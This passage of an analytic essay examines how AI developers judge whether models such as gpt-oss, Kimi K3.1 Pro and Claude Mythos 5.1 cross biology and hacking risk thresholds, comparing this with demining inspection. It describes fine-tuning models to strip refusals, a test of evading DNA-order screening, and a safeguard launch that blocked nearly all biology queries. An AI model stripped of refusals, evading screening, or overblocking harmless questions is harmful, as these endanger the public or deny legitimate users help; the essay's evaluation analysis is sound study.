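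Wallace and colleagues give a plausible reason why training helped so little with hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, but the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, and browsing found useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. More hacking exercises would not obviously fix these problems, but a better general-purpose model might not have them.

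They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again, using the formula

> share of exercises solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = k^α

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α were 0.5, a hundred attempts would count as only ten independent ones. Wallace and colleagues made what they call a naive estimate from their scores that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional exercises. They add that well-resourced attackers might manage that many when searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

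### Below the threshold, or no worse than the rest

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. These two conclusions need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

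The absolute argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and o3 is below High, so gpt-oss is below High too. This is release by comparison again, improved because OpenAI first did its best to make the new model stronger. The argument looks sound for hacking, because Wallace and colleagues considered o3 well below the threshold. There was much less room for error in biology. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to High, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, whose system card came out 19 days before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

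Because the margin is so small, any weakness in the fine-tuning matters. Wallace and colleagues list several, including small training sets, basic software around the model, and no attempt to put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Fixing any of these might have raised the score by a few points, which might have been enough to reach the threshold.

An expiry date is also of little use for a claim about gpt-oss. Deminers who learn that they searched a field badly can fence it off again, but if OpenAI reassesses the model and finds a problem, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

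The marginal argument is that releasing a model gives attackers little if people can already download equally capable ones. It doesn't require the model to lack any dangerous capability, so it could justify releasing a dangerous model because equally dangerous ones were already available.

The evidence for the marginal argument is fairly good for gpt-oss. OpenAI compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but at least one of the others came close on most tests, and it was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, and doing so would probably have narrowed the gap.

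However, the result depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, which scored three to five points lower in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, which made gpt-oss look like less of an advance.

Small improvements also add up. If ten developers in turn release a model three points better than the best available, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but open models will have gained thirty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. They thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

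The argument that gpt-oss is below the threshold gets weaker as training methods improve, but the argument that attackers have little reason to use it gets stronger as better open models are released.

### METR's review

METR published its review of OpenAI's method in October 2025. OpenAI had shown it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR commented on these materials before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss, then checked the published paper to see what had changed.

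OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it did remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The comparison was about how OpenAI decides whether a model is High, the issue on which METR remained least satisfied.

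METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores, and retested all the models. It added the training data with planted protocol errors, specified the imagined attacker's resources, and gave results for a model trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers tell refusal from inability. METR counts eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

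The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for High. In explaining the request, METR notes that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One of OpenAI's outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. That seems reasonable, but without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the experts on every test in the set, and the argument that used o3 to place gpt-oss below High would have looked much weaker.

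Nobody outside OpenAI can say what would have followed, because OpenAI has not published which expert scores a model must beat. It describes the decision as "holistic". It told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't tell whether they have changed.

METR also mentions a case its review did not cover. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then download them without needing the start-up's money or skill.

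### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before release, rather than measure how dangerous it could become. It released the model in October 2026 and the weights in November. In its launch post, Moonshot describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, which is training on tasks after a model has learned from a large body of text.

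Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with this extra training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 90.5 per cent for the version without the cuts, 81 per cent for the released model, and 33.3 per cent for the original Kimi K3.

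With the security material left in, the extra training would have added 57.2 points. Removing it took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The rest presumably came from better general coding and persistence, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This fits what Wallace and colleagues saw a year earlier, when gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly for reasons that weren't specific to hacking.

A determined attacker might not notice the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts with the released model would achieve more than three attempts with the uncut one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the attacker would probably need more than five, but attackers working on their own copy of a program can usually make extra attempts.

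An 81 per cent success rate can't support an inability argument, and Moonshot did not make one. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To show that it had met this aim, Moonshot said its model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

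This is also an argument about marginal risk, but it uses a different baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models that anyone could download, whereas Moonshot's frontier includes closed models, whose developers can monitor users and block attacks. A model can be behind that frontier and still give attackers something new. Moonshot's model may not have done so on the company's own test, where Moonshot scored DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash at 85.7 per cent.

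The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a less reassuring result on whole-network attacks. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with its American counterpart, had found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach this level. By that measure, Moonshot's release increased the hacking capability available for download, though it did not exceed what closed models could already do.

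### Whether a removed ability can come back

Moonshot's 81 per cent applies to the model as released. It doesn't show how quickly the missing 9.5 points would return if somebody trained the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

OpenAI's method could answer this, and Moonshot is well placed to use it because it also has the version trained without the cuts. Testers would retrain the released model on security material in stages, and after each stage calculate

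> share restored = (score after retraining − 81.0) / (90.5 − 81.0)

A model that climbed to 88 per cent would have regained about 74 per cent of what the cuts removed. The amount of training it needed to get there matters more than the final figure. Testers would therefore need to compare it with a second model of similar general skill whose developer had filtered out security material from the start. If the released model reached 90 per cent after a few dozen examples and the comparison model needed a hundred thousand, the cuts had mostly hidden the ability, much as a password lock does. If both needed the same amount of training, the ability was gone, and an attacker would have to teach it from scratch. For hacking, that may take only modest effort, since many exercises and solutions are public.

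The gpt-oss experiments offer some indirect evidence about what attackers gain by adding back data that was removed from training. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's original training but not in o4-mini's, and the two models did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little quickly by adding such data back. But halving the data is a poor test of removing it, because a model that has read something ten times may know it as well as one that has read it twenty times. Wallace and colleagues also cite O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which argues that filtering the original training data makes open-weight models harder to tamper with.

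Tests can show at best that teams with a stated budget, data and methods failed to restore an ability, not that it can never come back. Each team's whole effort counts as one trial, so trials would be few. Even if five independent teams all failed, 45 per cent of such teams might still succeed. With public weights, one success is enough, because the successful team can publish the retrained model.

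## Expert judgement and the weapons assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below its biology threshold partly because experts still beat the model on two tests. Thirteen months later, Anthropic could hardly make the same argument about Claude Mythos 5.1, because the system card dated 1 September 2026 reports that the model scored above Anthropic's marks for notable capability on most of the automated biology tests. Anthropic still concluded, mainly from the reports of people who had worked with the model, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon.

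Developers used to rely more on automatic marking. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anyone can compare the scores on such tests, but a test cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability if every new model beats the experts on it. On the virology questions with images, the experts averaged 0.22 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. When Anthropic updated the software for this test, two older models changed order, with Opus 5 falling from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rising from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not think either change means much.

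### The CB-2 threshold

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, is about known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one. CB-2, which came up in the comparison of Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8, is about novel weapons. To cross it, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist in a well-resourced team at every stage from design to deployment.

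A model can therefore greatly help such a team and still fall short of CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but thought that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also called its judgement about the threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models.

Claude Fable 5.1, the version on general release, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards. Anthropic relaxes some biology safeguards for vetted organisations. The claim that the model lacks the CB-2 capability therefore matters most when the user is one of those organisations or someone who has stolen the weights.

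### What Anthropic tested

| Evaluation | Who or what judged it | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | The experts, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Biologists' median 2; two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave 0 |
| Planning exercise with biologists | Independent specialists | Generalists came close to specialists |
| Two long virology tasks | Automatic marking | 0.81 and 0.87, against a mark of 0.80 |
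| Evading the checks on DNA orders | Automatic marking | Met all criteria for 1 target in 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences | Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people on design, and the 90th on prediction |
| Predicting whether harmless virus shells assemble | Dyno's unpublished measurements | Above the mark |

The card includes a second red-teaming exercise, in which Anthropic's own STEM fellows played the attackers. Their plans were rated only marginally feasible. The fellows said that the model helped them sort good ideas from bad, but that they needed their own expertise to ask it useful questions.

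Anthropic plans to drop the test on DNA orders because it doubts that a high score means a design would work. It calls the two Dyno tests necessary but insufficient, so a low score on them would be good evidence against CB-2, but a high score would not be enough to establish it.

The RNA test may also understate the model's ability. Participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $50, or less than half an hour of a specialist's pay. Participants had perhaps two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money. In a separate run, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight marked reports from an older model's attempts, and its scores rose on every measure. The reports may explain much of the gain, so the effect of the extra computing alone is unclear.

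However, this objection barely weakens the conclusion about CB-2. Anthropic already accepts that the model matches the best people on this test. A higher score would make the test even less useful as evidence of inability, but the case for inability rests on other evidence.

### Ratings from a small panel

In the red-teaming, experts developed a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and then rated how much the model had added. A score of 0 means it added nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, 3 means it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offered rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might have. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

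This is a null result from very few trials. The panel may have had fewer than ten members, and only three chemists' ratings appear in the card. The calculation for a model that never succeeds in testing also applies here. If none of three chemists gives a 4, up to 63 per cent of comparable chemists might still give one. With ten experts, the figure is 26 per cent.

The chemists' scores also differed by almost the whole scale. Perhaps they chose scenarios of very different difficulty, or understood the scale differently. One of them may also have been worse at getting help from the model. Each expert both elicited the model's ability and judged it, so a score of 0 could result from a weak model or from weak elicitation. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is error-prone even for very experienced researchers.

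It is also unclear what score a real world-leading specialist would get. Anthropic could find out the way detectors are tested, by planting a known target. It could ask a specialist to advise on a harmless problem, mix that advice with the model's, and have the panel rate both without knowing which was which. If the specialist mostly got 2s and 3s, the absence of 4s for the model would be very weak evidence that it falls short of a specialist.

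Another problem is that the red-teamers generally used an early version that Anthropic had prepared without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that this version shows the model's scientific weaknesses more strongly than the released one, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence. This weakens a claim of inability, because the experts may have judged a less capable model than the one customers got. The use of the early version might also explain why biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, although the automated tests showed modest gains.

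### Whether generalists can do without the specialist

The planning exercise, which Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group, comes closest to testing replacement. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists.

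The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise in this scenario, though specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems.

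This result is weak evidence that the model reaches the threshold, although Anthropic concludes overall that it does not. Writing a defensive plan is only a small part of the work CB-2 describes, and a specialist with a doctorate is not one of the world's few leading experts. Five teams are also too few to establish a difference. Even if the specialists had come first and second, there are only ten ways to pick two teams out of five, so luck alone would produce that result 10 per cent of the time.

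### The four weaknesses

Anthropic's main argument is that Mythos 5.1 has four disqualifying weaknesses. The model rarely has new ideas and tends to return to the same design however people prompt it. It has poor strategic judgement, building on whatever assumptions the user supplies and offering overly optimistic plans. It sometimes misreports the findings of published research, although it now almost never invents a citation. Finally, its plans can ignore limits the user has stated, such as the available laboratory space, and it gives estimates without expressing any doubt.

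An argument that explains why a model failed is better than a report only that it failed, because the explanation gives testers some reason to expect the model to fail at similar tasks.

But these weaknesses disqualify the model only if the team using it can't make up for them. Anthropic found that users who know how to challenge the model tend to catch its errors, while others carry them forward. A well-resourced team would probably include someone who can check a citation or notice that a plan needs more laboratory space than the team has. Better prompting and software also reduced the weaknesses somewhat. The model's shortage of ideas is harder to work around. Both generalists and specialists reported that the model did not supply ideas they lacked, and this gap remained "even with persistent effort". Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, but it depends heavily on this one observation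 from a small number of people.

Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 would be easier to trust if an outsider had checked it. Outside organisations helped to run and mark the tests, but Anthropic reports no independent review of the conclusion itself. Other risks have had more outside scrutiny. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's argument about misaligned models. That review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Biology also has qualified reviewers, such as SecureBio, which assesses models before release, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and has reported on an Anthropic Risk Report that came out before Mythos 5.1.

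### The November assessment

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision and quotes the new system card. The planning exercise had grown to 32 participants, half working on viruses that infect bacteria and half on rare-earth metals. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

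These figures suggest that the model now helps a great deal. Anthropic is cautious about its abilities because no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility and the model still makes subtle errors of judgement throughout its work. But the teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the low feasibility scores may be partly a result of poor tools, which an attacker with more time might replace.

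Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Different rules can give different verdicts. Suppose that Anthropic declared CB-2 crossed as soon as any expert gave a 4, and that each expert had a 5 per cent chance of giving one too generously. A panel of ten would then raise a false alarm 40 per cent of the time. Requiring half the panel to give a 4 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but could miss a model that replaces a specialist in only one field. Either rule might be defensible if Anthropic chose it before seeing the ratings. Without a rule, models may improve in modest steps without there ever being an obvious moment to change the verdict. Mowshowitz doubts that the present method would catch a sudden change in advance.

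Some newer tests depend less on opinion. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked its model to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The estimates are checked against the results, so nobody has to decide whether the model sounds like a world-leading expert. But 21 results is a small sample. If they were yes-or-no questions, a model that was right 70 per cent of the time would do significantly better than chance in only about 55 per cent of such tests. In another OpenAI test, the model has to invent a method for predicting biological data, and the method's accuracy and novelty are graded separately. This comes closer to testing the weakness on which Anthropic's argument depends, although somebody or something still has to grade the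 novelty.

### From ruling out a threshold to judging overall risk

Anthropic had a stricter rule for uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution, although it had not established that the model could help people with a basic science background develop weapons. Anthropic explains that better test scores meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" this ability. It then argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its safeguards met the standard its policy required.

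Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic says it may spend less time on that question if the relevant safeguards are already in place. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models and their safeguards together. In the September card, for example, the summary says that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, while the detailed section says only that it may have them. The difference has no practical effect because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards either way.

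The change seems sensible for CB-1, since more trials would take money and specialists' time without changing what Anthropic does. Overall risk also depends on things that no capability test can measure, such as whether the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in these safeguards. A report that covered only whether each model had crossed a threshold might never have mentioned it.

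But the same incident is an argument against the change, because a developer that stops trying to find out whether its model has a dangerous capability will not know how much damage a failed filter could do.

A threshold fixed in advance is also easier to enforce than an overall judgement, which weighs many things at once, some of them confidential, and which the company makes after seeing the results. A careful company can probably be trusted to make such a judgement, but one looking for a reason to release its model could use the same procedure to reach the answer it wanted. Anthropic can also revise its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. The revision may be an improvement, but readers who compare verdicts over time need to check whether the threshold has changed.

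The older standard still has much to recommend it for CB-2. Anthropic says it holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", which falls short of confidently ruling the capability out. It responded to this doubt much as it had with Opus 4, by giving Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than its weaker models. But Anthropic chose to add those safeguards when the verdict did not require them, so a future release could receive the same verdict without them.

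### Who pays for caution

Anthropic has sometimes blocked far too much, like the surveyors Keeley describes, whose overly wide boundaries kept farmers off good land. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Most of the people affected must have been students, doctors and researchers with harmless questions.

Whether surveyors and AI companies exaggerate danger or play it down depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. If a surveyor misses a mine, somebody may die at a known place on the surveyor's map. If the surveyor draws the boundary too wide, donors and farmers bear nearly all of the loss. An AI company bears much of the loss from its own excess caution, because customers whose questions are blocked can go to a competitor. It would bear only part of the harm from a weapon that its model had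 helped to create, and investigators might never trace the weapon back to the model.

A company therefore has little to lose by saying that a model may have crossed CB-1, since it has already built the safeguards and sells the model anyway. It has much more to lose by saying that a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, because governments might intervene and it would be harder to justify giving vetted customers a less restricted version. The pressure to find that a model falls short is probably greatest at this higher threshold, where the evidence also depends most on opinion.

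None of this means that Anthropic's evaluators were biased. Many of them presumably worry about missing something, as a surveyor does, and the company published results that count against its conclusion, including the generalists' success in the planning exercise. But the evaluators' worry affects the outcome only if they have a say in the decision. The outside experts don't decide whether a model crosses CB-2, and they may have biases of their own. A biosecurity specialist may see danger too readily, and a leading scientist may be reluctant to admit that a machine could do the same job.

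Keeley suggests training surveyors to set boundaries better. That makes sense if the problem is fear or lack of skill, but training would not remove an AI company's commercial interest in the answer. Outside evaluators would help more if companies could not limit what the evaluators examine or ignore what they find. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that access currently varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of the tests, and that no rule requires them to act on the findings.

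## Repeat inspection by outsiders

Inspectors from another organisation can check a demining team's work by searching a sample of the land again after the team finishes and before the land goes to its users. Demining programmes have done this under an international standard since 2000, and a 2012 review found that the inspections cost a great deal and turned up very little. That could mean that the deminers had done good work or that the inspectors had little chance of catching bad work. The same doubt applies to AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

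### A factory standard for minefields

GICHD's *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012) traces the method to a working group that included GICHD and Cranfield University, which in late 1999 was looking for a way to measure the quality of cleared land. The group chose ISO 2859, a standard for checking batches of factory goods. An inspector takes a random sample from a batch, counts the faulty items, and rejects the batch if there are too many. In IMAS 09.20, the version for minefields, the batch, or "lot", was a piece of cleared land, and each item was a square metre. The limit was 0.35 per cent, or 35 faulty square metres in 10,000.

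The size of the sample depended on the size of the lot, the future use of the land and the deminers' record. Inspectors checked more ground around a school than on poor grazing land, and a team with a good record could earn lighter inspections or none. In one of the standard's examples, inspectors search 444 of the 8,000 square metres of grazing land that a proven team has cleared. If they find nothing, that is supposed to give enough confidence that the whole lot is safe.

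A limit of 0.35 per cent, which may be strict for car parts, allows 28 mines in a lot of 8,000 square metres if each faulty square metre contains one. The standard compares the limit to a surgeon's risk of catching HIV when a glove breaks during an operation on an infected patient. But gloves rarely break, whereas a farmer walks over new ground all day. On land at the limit, someone who steps on 200 different square metres has an even chance of stepping on one that contains a mine.

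Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, objected to a proposal for a similar limit of about 0.3 per cent, or three devices per 1,000 square metres. Trevelyan, an engineer at the University of Western Australia, had records of how many devices deminers had removed from Afghan minefields. Most of those fields had contained fewer than three devices per 1,000 square metres before clearance, so a team could have met the limit there without removing any.

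IMAS 09.20 still required deminers to remove every mine, and the limit was only a rule for judging samples. But the rule was not much use for judging clearance, because an uncleared minefield would pass.

Trevelyan derived a stricter limit from land that people had already returned to. Few Afghan minefields had more than one device per 100 square metres. Trevelyan assumed that clearance removes 99 per cent of devices, which would leave most cleared fields with less than one per 10,000 square metres. Experience suggested that this was acceptable. Trevelyan put the right limit for Afghanistan between one device per 10,000 square metres and one per 100,000, which is 35 to 350 times stricter than 0.35 per cent. To confirm that a field met this limit, inspectors would have to search nearly the whole field again. They typically searched 5 or 10 per cent, often with much the same method as the deminers,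 so they might miss the same mines.

### The chance of finding one missed mine

GICHD hired a Swedish company, Preference Consulting, to work out how likely an inspection was to find anything. In its example, the lot is 1,350 square metres and the standard calls for a sample of 339. If deminers have missed one mine, and it is equally likely to be in any square metre, the chance that it lies in the sample is 339/1,350, or 25 per cent. For k missed mines, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

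> 1 − (1 − 339/1,350)ᵏ

The chance rises to 77 per cent with five missed mines, which is about what the 0.35 per cent limit allows in a lot of this size. The same calculation for the 8,000 square metres of grazing land gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing 28 missed mines, but less than 6 per cent of finding a single one. The sampling plan catches bad batches, as ISO 2859 intends, but it would probably miss the single mine that worries a farmer.

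When clearance is already good, a clean sample therefore lowers the chance that a mine remains only slightly. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that one mine remains in the smaller lot. If inspectors search a quarter of the land and find nothing, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent, even if they detect every mine they pass over.

### What the inspectors found

The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) visited Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Bosnia, Colombia, Croatia and Jordan. It identified the countries only by letter in its results so that nobody could compare them by name. None of the countries followed the standard exactly.

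| Country | Share of land sampled | Square metres sampled in 2010 | Found by inspectors | Found after handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% at most | 635,000 | 8 mines since 2004 | 58 items, 1998–2010 |
| B | 1% | 500,000 | 2 in 2010, 5 in 2009 | 83 items in 2010 (unofficial) |
| C | 10–30% | 2,637,729 | No mine since 2003, other ordnance about 14 times in ten years | None |
| D | 10%, on some sites | No figure | 2 in 2010, neither explosive | No figure |
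| E | 23% | 3,259,400 | None since 2006 | No figure |
| F | Mostly where mines had been | 14,000 | 3 mines since 2006 | No figure |

For 2010, GICHD gives totals of 7.1 million square metres, an estimated 5.9 million dollars and about six mines. The mine count is 5.7 before rounding, because GICHD used yearly averages for Countries A and F. It includes two finds from Country D that were large pieces of metal or something similar, even though the total area leaves Country D out. Removing them lowers the count to 3.7. But GICHD counted nothing for Country C, where inspectors had found missed ordnance about 14 times in ten years, all at destroyed ammunition stores. Adding a yearly average for those finds brings the count back to about five, so "about six" is roughly right, though partly by luck.

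This cost estimate is probably too low. GICHD assumed 82 cents per square metre, but its own estimates for Countries A, B and F were $1.66, $2.20 and about $4. Using those figures for the three countries brings the total to about $7 million, or well over $1 million for each item found. Inspection also commonly delayed the handover of a site by five to ten days.

GICHD concluded that clearance was generally very good and that inspection added almost no confidence. Preference Consulting wrote that under the standard's rules for rejecting lots, the best plan was "not to perform sampling at all".

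### Whether few finds mean good clearance

The finds after handover make that conclusion look hasty. In Country B, inspectors found two items in 2010, while people reportedly found 83 on land that the authorities had already handed over. The inspectors had sampled only 1 per cent of the land. If that sample had been random, two finds would suggest something like 200 missed items in the whole area. The true number could be far from 200, because two is a very small count, the inspectors partly chose places where mines were more likely, and GICHD's table doesn't specify whether the two items were explosive. Still, Country B's low count was not a sign of good clearance, because a 1 per cent sample would be expected to turn up only about two items even if the land still contained many.

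Country E's result is much stronger evidence. Inspectors there searched 23 per cent of that year's land, which covered roughly 14 million square metres, and found nothing. If deminers had missed 12 mines on that land, a random sample of that size would have contained at least one of them 96 per cent of the time. So the deminers probably missed fewer than 12, provided that the inspectors could detect mines that the deminers had missed. GICHD drew one conclusion from all the countries together, which hides how much stronger the evidence from Country E's zero is than that from Country B's two.

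Preference Consulting also found that clearance in Bosnia was far better than the standard required. This is weak evidence that the clearance was good, because many Afghan minefields would have met a similar standard before any mines were removed. GICHD's remaining argument was a general impression among deminers that countries without inspection clear land as well as countries with it. This impression is hard to check because, as GICHD admits, there are few official statistics on accidents on cleared land.

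The advice to inspect less may still have been right, because the money had better uses. At the 2025 worldwide average of about 700 anti-personnel mines per square kilometre of cleared minefield, 7 million square metres of uncleared land would contain around 5,000 mines. The comparison is crude, since the countries and years differ, but the difference between 5,000 mines and five is very large.

### Checking the product or the process

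GICHD distinguishes quality control (checking the finished product) from quality assurance (checking how people made it). Searching cleared land again is quality control. Quality assurance includes accrediting a demining organisation before it starts and visiting its teams while they work, for instance to check whether they are searching to the required depth. Only about 14 of roughly 50 active programmes inspected finished land, and the rest relied on checking the process.

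GICHD thought this was the better approach. Closer supervision might have kept teams from missing most of the items that inspectors found, especially where teams had not searched deep enough. Other items lay in ground that nobody had searched because the original survey had wrongly left it out. GICHD therefore wanted more checks on surveys, about which the standards offered little guidance. It recommended completely rewriting IMAS 09.20 and merging it into a new standard for all of land release, with inspection only where checks on the process did not give enough confidence.

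Some checks on the process are possible only while the work is under way. In Countries A and B, deminers had to investigate every detector signal, though they did not have to remove every scrap of metal. After it rains, an inspector can hardly see where they dug.

All six countries nevertheless wanted to keep inspecting finished land. They thought inspection made deminers more careful, particularly where commercial companies competed for contracts on price, but rarely argued that it made anyone more certain that the ground was clear. A team that fails an inspection can lose its reputation and may have to clear the land again at great expense. In Country A, failed inspections led to the re-clearance of 55,182 square metres in 2010.

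A team that leaves one mine behind in Country B has a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it, but inspection could still frighten deminers because careless work leaves other traces. Country A also fails a team for leaving a large piece of metal uninvestigated, and scrap is usually much more common than mines. If a careless team left 100 such pieces scattered over a site, a random 5 per cent sample of the site would almost certainly include at least one. Inspectors can therefore detect careless work reliably even when they are unlikely to find a particular mine. But GICHD's evidence for the effect on deminers comes from conversations with authorities and operators, and it does not compare teams that expected an inspection with teams that did not.

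To keep deminers careful and measure their work, Trevelyan suggested that supervisors scatter small metal targets over a minefield a day or so ahead of the deminers, then count how many the deminers recover. If deminers find all of 200 easy targets, supervisors can be about 87 per cent confident (Trevelyan rounds it to 90) that the deminers have covered at least 99 per cent of the area. Deeper targets would show how deep they can detect a mine. Deminers would also learn about their mistakes almost immediately, rather than weeks or months later.

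IMAS 09.20 told inspectors to choose squares at random, since judgement might introduce bias, whereas GICHD recommended concentrating on places where mines were more likely and on teams with poor records. Inspectors who choose likely places will find more mines, but they can't scale up the result to estimate how many remain. To do both, a programme would have to divide its effort between random and targeted inspection.

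### METR inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can test an AI model again or review how the developer tested it. OpenAI reports that outside teams took the first approach with GPT-5, using their own methods to assess capabilities including hacking and planning laboratory work. METR took the second approach with gpt-oss, commenting on OpenAI's method without running the experiments itself.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm long before release, while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't check the earlier internal use or the company's procedures.

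In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto publication. This improves on the terms for the misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed, although it made no redactions.

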